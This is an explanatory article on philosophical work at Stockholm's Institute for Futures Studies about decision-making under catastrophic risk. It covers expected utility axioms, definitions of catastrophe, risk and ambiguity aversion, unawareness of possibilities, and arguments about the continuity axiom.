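# Decision theory, risk and catastrophe at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm

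## The institute, the standard theory of choice and the meaning of catastrophe

The Institute for Futures Studies is an independent research foundation in Stockholm. Some of its philosophers study how a person or a government should choose when an option might end in disaster. According to the institute's *History of the Institute*, the Swedish government founded it in 1973 as a secretariat answerable to the Prime Minister's Office, on the advice of a commission led by the cabinet minister Alva Myrdal, and made it independent in 1987. The government still appoints the board, and a state subsidy and research grants fund the institute, according to *About us*. In its annual report for 2023, the institute counted more than 100 researchers and 65 projects, in fields from sociology to philosophy. Gustaf Arrhenius, a professor of practical philosophy who works mainly on obligations to future generations,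 became director in November 2014 and still held the post in May 2026. That month the institute reported on one of his lectures in *The climate debate underestimates the risk of catastrophic outcomes*. He argued that unlikely disasters must count in climate policy, much as people insure houses that will probably never burn down.

H. Orri Stefánsson has written much of the work on catastrophe. According to his Stockholm University page, he is professor of practical philosophy there and only a part-time researcher at the institute. He became a Wallenberg Academy Fellow in 2023, and the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, which funds his project, describes it in *How should we make decisions about potential catastrophes?* Wlodek Rabinowicz is professor emeritus at Lund University, and his page there lists the institute's climate ethics programme, which Arrhenius leads, among his projects.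 Björn Lundgren, now a senior research fellow at a German university, is still on the institute's list of *Affiliated Researchers*. These researchers publish as individuals, often with several affiliations, and their work is not a doctrine of the institute. Stefánsson's survey article *Catastrophic Risk* (2020), for example, lists his affiliations as Stockholm University, the Swedish Collegium for Advanced Study and the institute.

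### Expected utility and its axioms

The common starting point is expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice when the probabilities are known. The chooser gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, which measures how desirable the outcome is. The expected utility of an option A is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

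EU(A) = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + … + pₙ·u(oₙ)

An expected utility maximiser picks an option for which this sum is highest.

A ferry captain must decide whether to sail when there may be a storm. Staying in port has utility 0, a calm crossing 10, and a crossing through a storm −40. If the chance of a storm is 0.1, sailing has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−40) = 5, and the captain should sail. If the chance is 0.3, its expected utility is 7 − 12 = −5, and the captain should stay. The two options are equally good when the chance is 0.2.

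Those utilities were simply assumed. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who developed the most widely used version of the theory in the 1940s, showed how to derive utilities from a person's preferences between gambles. In *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, Stefánsson illustrates the method with someone who prefers apples to bananas and bananas to citrus fruit. She can have either a banana for sure or a gamble between an apple and a citrus fruit, and the chance of the apple is raised until she no longer cares which option she gets. If that happens at 0.75, the banana's utility is three quarters of the way from that of the citrus fruit to that of the apple. The zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, but the ratios between differences in utility are not.

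The method works only for people whose preferences obey certain axioms, three of which matter in what follows. One of these, transitivity, requires that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. The usual defence is that anyone who violates it can be exploited. Suppose a man finds Y at least as good as X and Z at least as good as Y, yet strictly prefers X to Z. He starts with X, swaps it for Y, swaps Y for Z, and then pays a little to get X back. He again has X but less money, and the cycle can repeat.

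Independence is the axiom that what two gambles have in common should not affect which one a person prefers. If a woman prefers one raffle to another, and the organiser adds the same number of blank tickets to both, she should still prefer the first. But many people's preferences flip in cases roughly like this, and much of the dispute about aversion to risk starts from such cases.

Continuity is the axiom that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as getting B for sure. Let C be one's own death, B the status quo, and A the status quo plus £10. Continuity then implies that a person should accept some chance of death, perhaps a tiny one, for £10. Many people recoil at this, but Stefánsson points out that they would presumably cross a street to pick up a £10 note they had dropped, which also carries a small chance of death.

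Two further axioms are less disputed here. Completeness requires that the chooser can compare any two options. The other requires that only the final probabilities of outcomes matter, whether they come from a single draw or a string of coin tosses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person who satisfies the axioms ranks options as if by expected utility, for some assignment of utilities to outcomes. Anyone who wants to depart from expected utility when catastrophe is possible therefore has to say which axiom to give up.

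An expected utility maximiser gives catastrophe no special treatment. Suppose a catastrophe has utility −1,000 and its absence has utility 0. Cutting its probability from 0.51 to 0.50 raises expected utility from −510 to −500, and cutting it from 0.01 to 0 raises expected utility from −10 to 0. Both gains are 10. The gains are equal however bad the catastrophe is, because each cut is worth −0.01 × u(C), where u(C) is the catastrophe's utility. Eliminating the risk is therefore worth no more than reducing it by one percentage point and leaving it at 50%. In *Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson asks whether that can be right when the stakes are catastrophic.

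The maximiser will still go to great lengths to avoid a catastrophe. If the catastrophe has utility −1,000,000, a one-in-a-thousand chance of it weighs as much as a certain loss of 1,000. But the theory adds no further penalty for an outcome being a catastrophe, beyond how bad it is. A modest gain will always outweigh the catastrophe if the gain is likely enough and the catastrophe unlikely enough.

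Stefánsson mentions two common reasons for thinking that rational people maximise expected utility. One is the axioms of expected utility theory. The other is that maximisers can expect to do better in the long run. The second reason looks weaker here, since a bad enough catastrophe may leave no long run in which to recover the loss.

### Three definitions of catastrophe

On 11 November 2000 a funicular train at Kaprun, in the Austrian Alps, caught fire soon after leaving the valley station and stopped in a tunnel, and 155 people died. The country mourned for two days and the regional governor spoke of a catastrophe. Stefánsson opens his article by comparing this fire with the 552 deaths on Austria's roads in what he takes to be the same year. Few would call those deaths a catastrophe, and the steady fall in their number was even a reason to celebrate. Stefánsson misdates the fire to 2010.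 The 552 road deaths do belong to that year, according to a table from a road safety observatory in Athens (NRSO's *Basic road fatalities figures* cover the European Union from 2001). In 2001, the year in the table closest to the fire, 958 people died on Austrian roads, about six times as many as at Kaprun. The correct dates therefore make it more puzzling that people call the fire a catastrophe but not the road deaths.

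A definition of catastrophe should account for this or come with a reason for rejecting it. It must also specify for whom an event is a catastrophe. A toddler's death is a catastrophe for the parents but typically not for society. Kaprun was a catastrophe for Austria, or at least for the state of Salzburg, and the Spanish flu, which killed perhaps 50 to 100 million people, was a catastrophe for the world.

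The philosopher Martin Peterson proposed a threshold of utility. In the simplest version, an outcome o is catastrophic for an agent i when uᵢ(o) ≤ n, where n is a fixed value on that agent's utility scale. The agent can be a whole society, or the social planner who chooses for it. We can set n so that the Kaprun fire falls below it and a single fatal car crash stays above it. The 552 road deaths taken together are harder to classify, because utility attaches to outcomes and it is unclear how many outcomes these deaths are. Stefánsson imagines a government that raises the speed limit, causing 155 extra deaths over four months. It is natural to treat those deaths as one outcome of one decision, and that outcome may well fall below n. If no single decision caused the deaths, it is more natural to treat them as many separate outcomes, none of them catastrophic.

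What counts as a catastrophe on Peterson's definition thus depends on how one divides the world into outcomes. This matters if a society uses a more cautious rule for catastrophic risks than for ordinary ones. Whether it should apply that rule to traffic would depend on how it described the outcomes, even if the number of dead stayed the same. Expected utility maximisers avoid the problem only because they attach no special significance to crossing the threshold n. Peterson proved that aversion to catastrophe in this sense conflicts even with principles weaker than expected utility theory.

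Ralph Keeney's definition of "more catastrophic", from a 1980 paper on public risk, is now widespread in theoretical economics. It applies to risks, not single outcomes. If (p, k) is a probability p of k deaths, then (p, k) is more catastrophic than (p′, k′) when pk = p′k′ and k is greater than k′. Both risks have the same expected number of deaths, but the more catastrophic one is less likely to occur and would kill more people at once. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is more catastrophic than one certain death.

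Stefánsson has to invent numbers to test this on trains and roads. In his example, exactly one person dies on the roads every day, and each day there is a 1/155 chance of a train accident that kills exactly 155. Both risks have an expected toll of one death a day, and the train risk is the more catastrophic, as most people would expect. The definition doesn't rank the two risks on the real figures, because it requires equal expected deaths. With 552 road deaths a year, that would hold only if Austria could also expect three or four fires like Kaprun every year. Stefánsson thinks the restriction is defensible, because Keeney wanted to isolate people's aversion to deaths that come together from their aversion to deaths as such. The variable k can also stand for losses other than deaths, such as insect species or hectares of forest. It probably should stand for something as broad as total loss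 of welfare, since the same number of deaths can leave one society intact and break another.

His more serious complaint is that the definition needs exact probabilities. Nobody has these for artificial intelligence or for geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate system. A society that used Keeney's definition to identify catastrophic risks that need special care would get no guidance about the risks people usually have in mind.

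Where Keeney's definition does apply, avoiding catastrophe can conflict with equality, and someone who cares about both will have to trade one against the other. Ann and Bob are the only doctors in a remote village. Under one option, exactly one of them dies, and each is equally likely to be the one. Under the other, there is an even chance that both die or neither does. Each option has one expected death. The second is more catastrophic, and the village has good reason to fear it, but it also ensures that Ann and Bob share the same fate. A similar conflict arises over fair shares of risk. If the choice is between Ann's certain death and an independent 0.5 risk for each doctor, the second option spreads the risk evenly but carries a 0.25 chance that the village loses both.

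Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, defined catastrophe more loosely in a 2004 book, as something that does harm "so great and sudden as to seem discontinuous with the flow of events" before it. Of the three definitions, this one fits the Austrian case most easily, because the fire was a break from the usual course of events, while the road deaths, singly or added up, were part of it. Stefánsson finds faults in the other two definitions but lists none in Posner's, though it has problems too. "Sudden" suits a burning train better than a slowly warming climate, and the definition doesn't specify to whom the harm must seem discontinuous.

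Posner's definition also poses the greatest challenge to expected utility theory. On the other two definitions, a catastrophe can differ only slightly from an outcome that is not one. A slight improvement can lift an outcome above Peterson's threshold, and a single potential death can reverse one of Keeney's comparisons. If catastrophes are separate from ordinary losses in some important sense, a rule that trades them smoothly against small gains may be wrong, and continuity is the axiom to question. Stefánsson does not choose between the three definitions.

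### How much the chooser knows

The expected utility formula needs exact probabilities, as Keeney's definition does, so the lack of them is a problem for both. Stefánsson therefore sorts catastrophic risks by how much the chooser knows. He uses "risk" whether or not the probabilities are known, while economists, following Frank Knight, often keep that word for choices with known probabilities and speak of "uncertainty" when the probabilities are unknown.

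His example of a known probability, in 2020, was the chance of an asteroid striking the Earth, which scientists can calculate with good confidence. The formula can be applied unchanged in this case, but it is still an open question whether to follow it, for instance whether a government may ignore a risk once its probability is small enough.

With climate change, a decision maker can often only compare likelihoods. The economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman wrote in 2015 that there was at least a 10% chance of catastrophic social and economic consequences. That estimate is too imprecise to put into the formula, but it implies that such a catastrophe is at least as likely as drawing the one yellow ball from an urn that also holds nine red ones. If the probability also has an upper limit, say 20%, the decision maker can use the whole range from 10% to 20%, and decision theorists have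 devised rules for doing so.

Stefánsson put the existential risk from AI lower still, among dangers of which people are merely aware. He wrote that experts were often willing to name a probability of human extinction but would readily accept that it was a guess, and he doubted that it was prudent to base decisions on such guesses. In a later interview, the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's *Better decision making tools for an uncertain world*, he said that not many people can claim to know the probability of an AI disaster, though most would agree that the technology carries risks. His classification is open to dispute, because anyone with good grounds for thinking extinction through AI more likely than extinction through an asteroid already has a comparative likelihood. For that person, the risk belongs at the same level as climate change. A danger's level therefore depends on the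 evidence at a given time, and a judgement from 2020 may not remain correct.

Unawareness ranks lowest, when the chooser has not thought of the catastrophe at all. Stefánsson told the foundation that the early industrialists did not realise their activities would change the climate. It makes little sense to ask how they should have responded to a danger they did not suspect. Whether they should have suspected it is a question about rational belief, not rational choice. A government considering whether to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, however, might suspect that there are outcomes nobody has thought of. This is conscious unawareness, and such a government does face a choice. In 2020 Stefánsson saw no consensus on how it should make that choice.

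## Aversion to risk, ambiguity and unknown possibilities

Many people would rather have £50 than a coin toss for £100. Economists call people risk averse when they prefer a sure sum to a gamble with the same expected sum. Expected utility theory can explain this preference only by the utility money has for a person, so two people who agree about the probabilities can disagree about the toss only if money has different utilities for them. Suppose that for one woman £0 has utility 0, £50 has utility 7 and £100 has utility 10, because the second £50 would do less for her than the first. The toss then has an expected utility of 5, so she takes the £50.

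From here on, risk aversion is meant in a stronger sense, as a preference for a less spread-out gamble over a more spread-out one with the same expected utility. An expected utility maximiser is never risk averse in this sense. She is indifferent between the toss, which has an expected utility of 5, and a sure outcome with utility 5. If a rational person may prefer the sure outcome, she may also be more cautious about catastrophes than their badness and probability explain.

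### Two complaints about the orthodox account

In *What Is Risk Aversion?* (2017), Stefánsson and Richard Bradley, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argue that the orthodox account conflates attitudes to quantities of a good with attitudes to risk itself. They retell Bengt Hansson's story of a professional gambler who refuses to swap his one copy of a book he is fond of for an even chance of three copies or none. A decision analyst concludes that he is risk averse. The gambler replies that this is nonsense, because a second and third copy are worth almost nothing to him. Someone else might value each copy equally but refuse the swap because she hates gambling. The orthodox theory gives both people the same utility curve, although their reasons differ.

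They also complain that the theory condemns choices that do not seem irrational. The best-known examples come from the French economist Maurice Allais. In one version, the chooser draws one of 100 numbered tickets:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |

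Many people prefer B to A, because A could leave them with nothing when they could have had a million for sure. They also prefer C to D, because they will probably win nothing either way and C has the bigger prize. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D. Independence therefore requires the chooser to ignore those tickets. Without them the two choices are identical, so no assignment of utilities favours both B and C.

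Small bets are also a problem for explaining risk aversion by diminishing utility, as the economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000. Suppose a woman would refuse an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11, however rich she was. If diminishing utility is the reason, the eleventh dollar she could win is worth at most 10/11 as much to her as the tenth-to-last dollar she already has. She would refuse the same bet if she were $21 richer, so a dollar loses at least another eleventh of its value with every further $21. The 200th extra dollar is then worth at most (10/11)¹⁰, or 39%, of that tenth-to-last dollar. At this rate, the total utility of extra dollars is limited however many she wins, so a large enough loss would outweigh any gain.

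Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), in *How Valuable are Chances?*, cite Rabin's result that, under expected utility theory, anyone who always refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum. They concede that few people may refuse the small bet so consistently, but their argument requires only that a rational person could do so and still accept the large one.

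### A separate function for risk

Rank-dependent utility theory lets a chooser give better outcomes less weight than their probabilities. Put an option's outcomes in order from the worst, o₁, to the best, oₙ. Start with the utility of the worst, which the option guarantees. Then add each improvement, multiplied by r(the probability of doing at least that well):

RDU(A) = u(o₁) + r(P(o₂ or better))·[u(o₂) − u(o₁)] + … + r(P(oₙ))·[u(oₙ) − u(oₙ₋₁)]

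The function r never falls, and it runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(x) = x, the formula gives expected utility. If r(x) = x², the chooser is cautious. A gamble with an even chance of losing 1 unit of utility or gaining 2 has an expected utility of 0.5, so an expected utility maximiser accepts it. The cautious chooser starts from −1 and adds r(0.5) × 3 = 0.25 × 3, which gives −0.25, so she refuses.

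The same function permits Allais's choices. Let $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities 0, 1 and 2. A is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, less than B's 1, and C is worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02, more than D's 0.0121. The function also changes the value of reducing a catastrophic risk. In the earlier example, cutting the risk from 0.51 to 0.50 and cutting it from 0.01 to 0 were each worth 10. With r(x) = x², the first cut is worth 9.9 and the second, which eliminates the risk, is worth 19.9.

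The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a version called risk-weighted expected utility, which allows rational people to differ in r as well as in their beliefs and desires. In a passage quoted in *What is Risk Aversion?*, she writes that r corresponds to neither beliefs nor desires and measures how a person "structures the potential realizations of some of his aims". Stefánsson and Bradley object that r seems to represent a kind of desire. On the usual view, which Buchak shares, a desire is an attitude we try to make the world fit. Suppose Bob values every dollar equally but prefers $5 for sure to a gamble with an expected $5. He would like the world to contain the sure $5, and he will hedge his bets to bring that about. This looks like a desire about how chances are spread, so a function that is independent of his desires seems the wrong way to represent it. Buchak would say that r describes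 how Bob pursues his aims and is not itself one of them. The dispute is more than verbal, because the two theories differ when the probabilities are unknown.

### Valuing chances themselves

Stefánsson and Bradley propose that people value chances as well as ordinary goods. They extend Richard Jeffrey's theory, in which desires attach to propositions, to cover propositions about chances. "I have a 50% chance of $100" can then be more or less desirable, just as "I have $100" can.

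Orthodox theory restricts such desires in two ways. Linearity requires that a gamble's value equal the sum of the values of its prizes, each multiplied by its chance. Chance neutrality requires that once we know which outcome occurred, its earlier chance does not matter, so a lottery winner should be no happier to learn that her odds were one in ten billion.

Stefánsson and Bradley prove that chance neutrality and David Lewis's Principal Principle together imply linearity. The value of a gamble is the average value of the ways it can turn out, such as "winning after a gamble with these chances" and "losing after a gamble with these chances", weighted by the chooser's confidence in each. According to the Principal Principle, her confidence should match the chances she knows, so the weights are the chances. If she is also chance neutral, "after a gamble with these chances" makes no difference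 to value. The value of the gamble is then linear: it is the average of the values of winning and losing, weighted by their chances. Stefánsson and Bradley accept Lewis's principle but think that cases like Rabin's discredit linearity as a requirement of rationality, so they conclude that rationality does not require chance neutrality either.

Suppose a woman values money in proportion to its amount, with $100 worth 1 and $50 worth 0.5, but values a half chance of $100 at only 0.25. She violates linearity, which would put the half chance at 0.5, and she prefers any sure sum above $25 to the gamble. For the average to be 0.25, the outcomes must have different values when they follow a gamble, which violates chance neutrality. Winning might then be worth 0.9, and ending up with nothing −0.4. But a person can violate chance neutrality without being risk averse. If winning were worth 1.2 and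 ending up with nothing −0.2, the average would be 0.5, which satisfies linearity.

Some people seem to care about chances in this way. Ann climbs mountains partly to confront danger, though she has no wish to die. She would value an equally exciting simulated climb far less. Bob does not want the watch his father is giving away, but is outraged when his father plans to give it to Bob's sibling. He is content once his father agrees to toss a coin.

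Defenders of expected utility often reply that we have described the outcomes too crudely. John Broome and others would say that Bob faces two outcomes, "no watch and fair treatment" and "no watch and unfair treatment". In Allais's case, the $0 in gamble A becomes "$0 and disappointment", and choosing B and C no longer violates independence. Stefánsson and Bradley answer that this saves chance neutrality only in form, because the new descriptions have chances built into them. Without restrictions, redescribing outcomes could also make any choice consistent with expected utility. They present their own theory as a restricted version of this method, since it adds only objective chances to the outcomes. The theory is still very permissive, because it does not limit how the value of a chance may rise with its size.

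Stefánsson recounts that Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern expected utility theory, made Allais's choices himself, then decided that he had made a mistake and changed his preferences to fit the theory. Many economists have held that utility is only a way to represent choices, so it does not matter if one utility curve represents two states of mind. That view may be enough for predicting behaviour, but a government choosing a policy needs utilities that do not depend on that choice.

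### When the probabilities are unknown

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known over unknown probabilities. Suppose a woman is offered a bet on each of two coins, and each bet wins $10 if the coin lands heads. She knows that the first coin is fair and that the second has either two heads or two tails, but she has no idea which of these the second coin has. She is equally confident of heads on both coins, so expected utility theory and Buchak's theory imply that she should pay the same for both bets. Yet many people would pay more to bet on the fair coin. *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Stefánsson 2019) reports that experimenters have found ambiguity aversion among students, trade union leaders, actuaries and executives.

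If chances have value, the two bets give her different things. The bet on the fair coin is sure to give her a half chance of $10. The bet on the unknown coin gives her either no chance of $10 or certainty of it, and its value is the average of these. If no chance is worth 0 and certainty is worth 1, the bet on the unknown coin is worth 0.5, so she should prefer the fair coin if a half chance is worth more than 0.5 to her.

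But the risk-averse woman who valued a half chance at 0.25 would then prefer the unknown coin. *What is Risk Aversion?* avoids this result by letting money have diminishing value as well. If a half chance of $100 is worth 0.6 and $50 is worth 0.7, a person takes the $50 over the gamble and also prefers the fair coin. Many people behave this way. Such a person is risk averse in the economists' sense but risk seeking in the stronger sense, because they prefer the half chance, worth 0.6, to a sure outcome worth 0.5.

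In a later article, Stefánsson draws a curve on which each extra bit of chance adds less value than the last until close to certainty, where the curve bends upwards to allow for Allais's choices. The chooser likes ambiguity where the curve bends upwards. This is awkward for catastrophic risk, because a small risk of catastrophe is a near-certain chance of safety. Suppose that, near certainty, the value of a chance of safety is the square of its probability. A known 1% risk then has a value of 0.99² = 0.9801. A risk that is equally likely to be 0% or 2% has a value of 0.9802, the average of 1 and 0.9604. Someone who would pay extra to eliminate the last percentage point of risk therefore slightly prefers the ambiguous risk to the known one.

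Theorists also disagree about whether ambiguity aversion is rational. Some say it is generally irrational, and some admirers of Buchak's theory see its omission of ambiguity aversion as a merit. The economist Marc Fleurbaey allows ambiguity aversion in personal choices but perhaps not in social ones, which would rule it out for a government.

The account of chances also requires the chooser to judge how likely each possible chance is. On climate change she may be unable to do this, and may know only that the probability of catastrophe lies between 0.1 and 0.2. Stefánsson mentions two rules for such cases. One is maxmin expected utility, from Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, which compares options by their lowest expected utility across the range. If a catastrophe has a utility of −1,000 and its absence 0, doing nothing has an expected utility between −200 and −100. If a policy that removes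 the risk has a utility of −160, the maxmin chooser compares −200 with −160 and adopts the policy.

Stefánsson suggests that the maxmin rule may be too cautious. A weighted variant averages each option's lowest and highest expected utility, with weights that reflect how optimistic the chooser is. With equal weights, doing nothing is worth −150 and the policy −160, so she rejects the policy. She would adopt it only if she gave the highest expected utility of doing nothing a weight below 0.4, and the rule doesn't specify what weight to use. The maxmin rule needs no weights but depends heavily on the upper limit of the probability range. If that limit rose to 0.3, the chooser would pay up to 300 to remove the risk, however thin the evidence for the new limit. If she knows no probabilities, she could compare options by their worst outcomes alone. In this example she would then pay up to 1,000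 to remove the risk, however unlikely the catastrophe was.

### Ambiguity behind the veil of ignorance

Attitudes to ambiguity may also affect how a society should distribute welfare. In a veil of ignorance argument, people choose between societies without knowing who they will be. The economist John Harsanyi used such an argument to defend utilitarianism, and the philosopher John Rawls used one to defend absolute priority for the worst off. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak supports a view on which everyone's interests matter, but those of the relatively worse off matter more.

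Stefánsson keeps most of Buchak's argument. He assumes that choices behind the veil reveal which distributions are better, and that the choosers agree on how to compare different people's welfare. He also keeps her premise that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we do not know, we should take the least risky option within reason. But he changes what the choosers know about their chances of ending up in each position. Harsanyi and Buchak give them exact probabilities, Rawls gives them none, and Stefánsson gives them some idea of the probabilities but leaves them unsure. He argues that ambiguity aversion is a form of risk aversion, because an ambiguity-averse person prefers a narrow spread of possible chances to a wide one with the same average. Since reasonable people often have this attitude, it follows from the premise about caution that the choosers must have it too.

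The result is a form of egalitarianism that he calls distribution-sensitive utilitarianism, in which the value a life adds to a society depends partly on how other people fare. In his example, half the population have lives worth 9 considered on their own, and the other half have lives worth 4. A standard utilitarian values this society at the average, 6.5. If inequality lowers what each life contributes, the same lives might count for only 3 and 2, and the average is 2.5. If the choosers were chance neutral, they would count each life the same whatever others had, and the argument would lead back to utilitarianism. The result also excludes prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is in absolute terms, because prioritarians count each life independently of the rest.

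Stefánsson notes that one can avoid this conclusion by denying that ambiguity aversion is rational, insisting on exact probabilities behind the veil, or denying that choices made there reveal anything about justice. He accepts that an argument so sensitive to small changes in its set-up may not settle the dispute. The argument also depends heavily on the premise about caution, which Buchak supports with the example of choosing a medical treatment for a stranger. A rule that seems right for that choice may not be right for a whole society, where extreme caution on behalf of some people can leave others much worse off.

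### Possibilities nobody has thought of

All these rules start from a list of possible outcomes. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Stefánsson and Katie Steele, a philosopher at the Australian National University, ask how to reason when the list may be incomplete. In one of their examples, set in Australia in the 1920s, a conservationist must decide whether to release a moth that may eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She considers only whether the moth will eat the cactus. It does not occur to her that it might eat native plants and become a pest itself. The real moth did eradicate the cactus, but some similar introductions ended badly.

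Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility if she could take it into account in her decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. By this definition, she is unaware of a possibility she has momentarily forgotten, as well as one that science has yet to discover. Their puzzle is that she cannot predict which new possibility she will think of, because predicting it would mean already thinking of it. But people do learn to recognise situations in which something unforeseen is likely to happen.

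They argue that becoming aware of a new possibility can change a person's beliefs radically and unpredictably, but that expecting to become more aware has quite predictable effects. A person can take these effects into account without departing far from standard theory. For example, the government that may reflect sunlight to cool the planet values the project at 10 and doing nothing at 0, based on the outcomes it can list. It thinks there is a 20% chance that something unforeseen will emerge, in which case it expects the project to be worth −60 on average. The project's expected utility is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−60) = −4, so the government should hold back. It might also postpone the decision, or prefer an option that it could reverse later.

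Steele and Stefánsson defend a norm for such reasoning, which they call Awareness Reflection, with a Dutch book argument. They argue that anyone who violates the norm can be led to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. In a later article, they extend their approach to life-changing personal decisions. The philosopher Laurie Paul holds that principles of rational choice give no guidance on many of these decisions, because the resulting experience will transform the person who chooses. Steele and Stefánsson think these decisions are best understood as cases in which a person expects to become aware of new possibilities.

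The 20% and the −60 are hard to justify. Many philosophers think nobody can sensibly assign a probability to a "catch-all" proposition, which says that something other than the listed possibilities is true. Steele and Stefánsson, among others, therefore define the space of possibilities by what a person is aware of, so that the space can grow.

De Canson (2024) argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that this departure from orthodox theory is unnecessary. She imagines someone with a wrapped book who thinks it may be a novel or poems and has never heard of short stories. On the orthodox view, this person already has some degree of confidence in the catch-all proposition "neither a novel nor poems". When she learns about short stories, she divides that proposition more finely, and de Canson holds that becoming more aware always consists in drawing finer distinctions like this. She sees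 no good reason to reject catch-all propositions, and notes that Steele and Stefánsson consider a limited catch-all of their own for people who expect their awareness to grow.

When a government suspects it has missed something, the two sides therefore disagree less than they first seem to, and both need to estimate how likely and how bad unforeseen outcomes are. Experience with similar decisions can help. Australia's record with imported species, for example, gives conservationists some idea of how often such releases go wrong, but no government has a comparable record of cooling the planet.

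## Whether a catastrophe can outweigh every ordinary gain

Suppose a government could give one person an extra minute of happy life by accepting some risk of human extinction. Let C be extinction, B a wonderful future for humanity, and A the same future plus the extra minute. Continuity implies that some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Many people think no such gamble exists, because no chance of an extra minute justifies any risk of extinction. Stefánsson (2021), in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the anti-continuity judgement and asks what else people who make it must give up.

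The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a rule of the same form, maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb, but anyone who followed it strictly would always choose B over a gamble with any chance of C, and so violate continuity.

Defenders of continuity can again point to people who cross a street for a dropped banknote. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, answer that this shows at most that taking such risks is reasonable. For continuity to be a requirement of rationality, refusing them must also be unreasonable. One objection is that someone who always refused would forgo a great deal over a lifetime, perhaps to avoid a very small total risk. They reply that a single refusal can be reasonable even if a policy of refusing is not. This reply is less useful to a government than to a pedestrian,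 because governments mostly choose between policies.

### Small steps towards disaster

The philosopher Larry Temkin argued in 2001 that it is hard to reject continuity in extreme cases while accepting it in others. He imagined a series of yearly incomes that starts above $1 million and falls to nothing, one dollar at a time. Between neighbouring incomes continuity seems harmless, because a large enough chance of gaining a dollar makes up for a small risk of losing one. Yet it seems that no chance of an extra dollar could justify a rich person risking everything. Temkin tried to prove that these judgements conflict, given transitivity and a substitution principle that follows from independence. According to that principle, replacing a prize in a gamble with an equally good one leaves the gamble equally good.

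Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that his proof begs the question. It assumes that outcomes have numerical utilities and that a gamble is worth its expected utility. Full continuity follows immediately, because any number between two others is a weighted average of them.

They then give a proof that works. Take five outcomes from a, the best, to e, a disaster, each slightly worse than the one before. Continuity between neighbours means that b is exactly as good as some gamble between a and c, c as some gamble between b and d, and d as some gamble between c and e. Suppose that in each gamble the better prize has a probability of 0.9. Now replace d, in the gamble that is as good as c, with the gamble that is as good as d. Then replace c in the same way in the gamble that is as good as b. The result is a compound gamble exactly as good as b:

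0.9 chance of a, 0.09 of b, 0.009 of c, 0.001 of e

Someone who has b for sure should therefore be willing to swap it for a gamble with a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster, although the most she can gain is the slight improvement from b to a. In a longer series the risk is smaller, but it never reaches zero.

This falls slightly short of full continuity, which would require a gamble between a and e alone, but it is just as unwelcome to anyone who makes the anti-continuity judgement. Jensen (2012) presents a stronger result in *Unacceptable risks and the continuity axiom*, and Stefánsson credits both papers with deriving the full axiom.

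Anyone who finds the conclusion unacceptable must reject one of the assumptions. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz regard giving up transitivity as a desperate measure. Substitution is more doubtful, because of cases like Allais's. Someone who values safety may find $1,000 for sure exactly as good as a 0.9 chance of $3,000, yet prefer a 0.45 chance of $3,000 to a 0.5 chance of $1,000. But rejecting substitution is not enough to avoid the conclusion, because Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also derive it without substitution, by assuming that continuity between neighbours holds for gambles as well as outcomes.

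One could also say that disaster is infinitely worse than a satisfactory outcome, so no finite series of small losses leads to it. Temkin's series would then have to contain a dollar whose loss was infinitely bad, which is hard to believe.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz conclude that continuity fails even between neighbouring incomes in the series. Somewhere in the series, a satisfactory income is followed by an unsatisfactory one, and a person who is sure of a satisfactory life may reasonably refuse to risk an unsatisfactory one for the sake of a dollar. Because the boundary is vague, nobody can point to a step at which continuity definitely fails, so it seems to hold everywhere. They compare this to the sorites, the ancient puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, but if it never did, a single grain would be a heap. Their solution preserves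 transitivity, but it also implies that losing one dollar matters enormously somewhere in the series.

### Trade-offs instead of independence

Stefánsson rejects independence, so he cannot use this proof. He considers someone who, when no risk is involved, wants as much as possible of some continuous quantity, such as lifetime income or social welfare. He ranks the outcomes from O₁, the worst, to Oₙ, the best, and keeps continuity between neighbours. In place of independence he assumes a "downward trade-off": if the worse prize in a gamble becomes one step worse, a higher probability of the better prize can make up for it. With five outcomes and invented probabilities, each line below is exactly as good as the next:

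O₄ for sure
0.9 chance of O₅, 0.1 of O₃
0.99 chance of O₅, 0.01 of O₂
0.999 chance of O₅, 0.001 of O₁

The second line follows from the first by continuity between neighbours, and the remaining lines follow by the downward trade-off. By transitivity, O₄ is exactly as good as a gamble that might end in the worst outcome and can improve on O₄ by only one step. To derive the full axiom, Stefánsson adds a matching principle for the better prize, which says that if the prize improves by one step, lowering its probability can cancel the improvement.

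Stefánsson blocks the derivation by setting a threshold for catastrophe and applying continuity between neighbours and the downward trade-off only to outcomes above it. If O₁ is the only catastrophe, the series stops at O₂, and one can accept the weakened principles, transitivity and the anti-continuity judgement together. But in income or welfare, the step from O₂ to O₁ may be no larger than the step from O₃ to O₂, and the consistency proof gives no reason to treat the step to O₁ differently.

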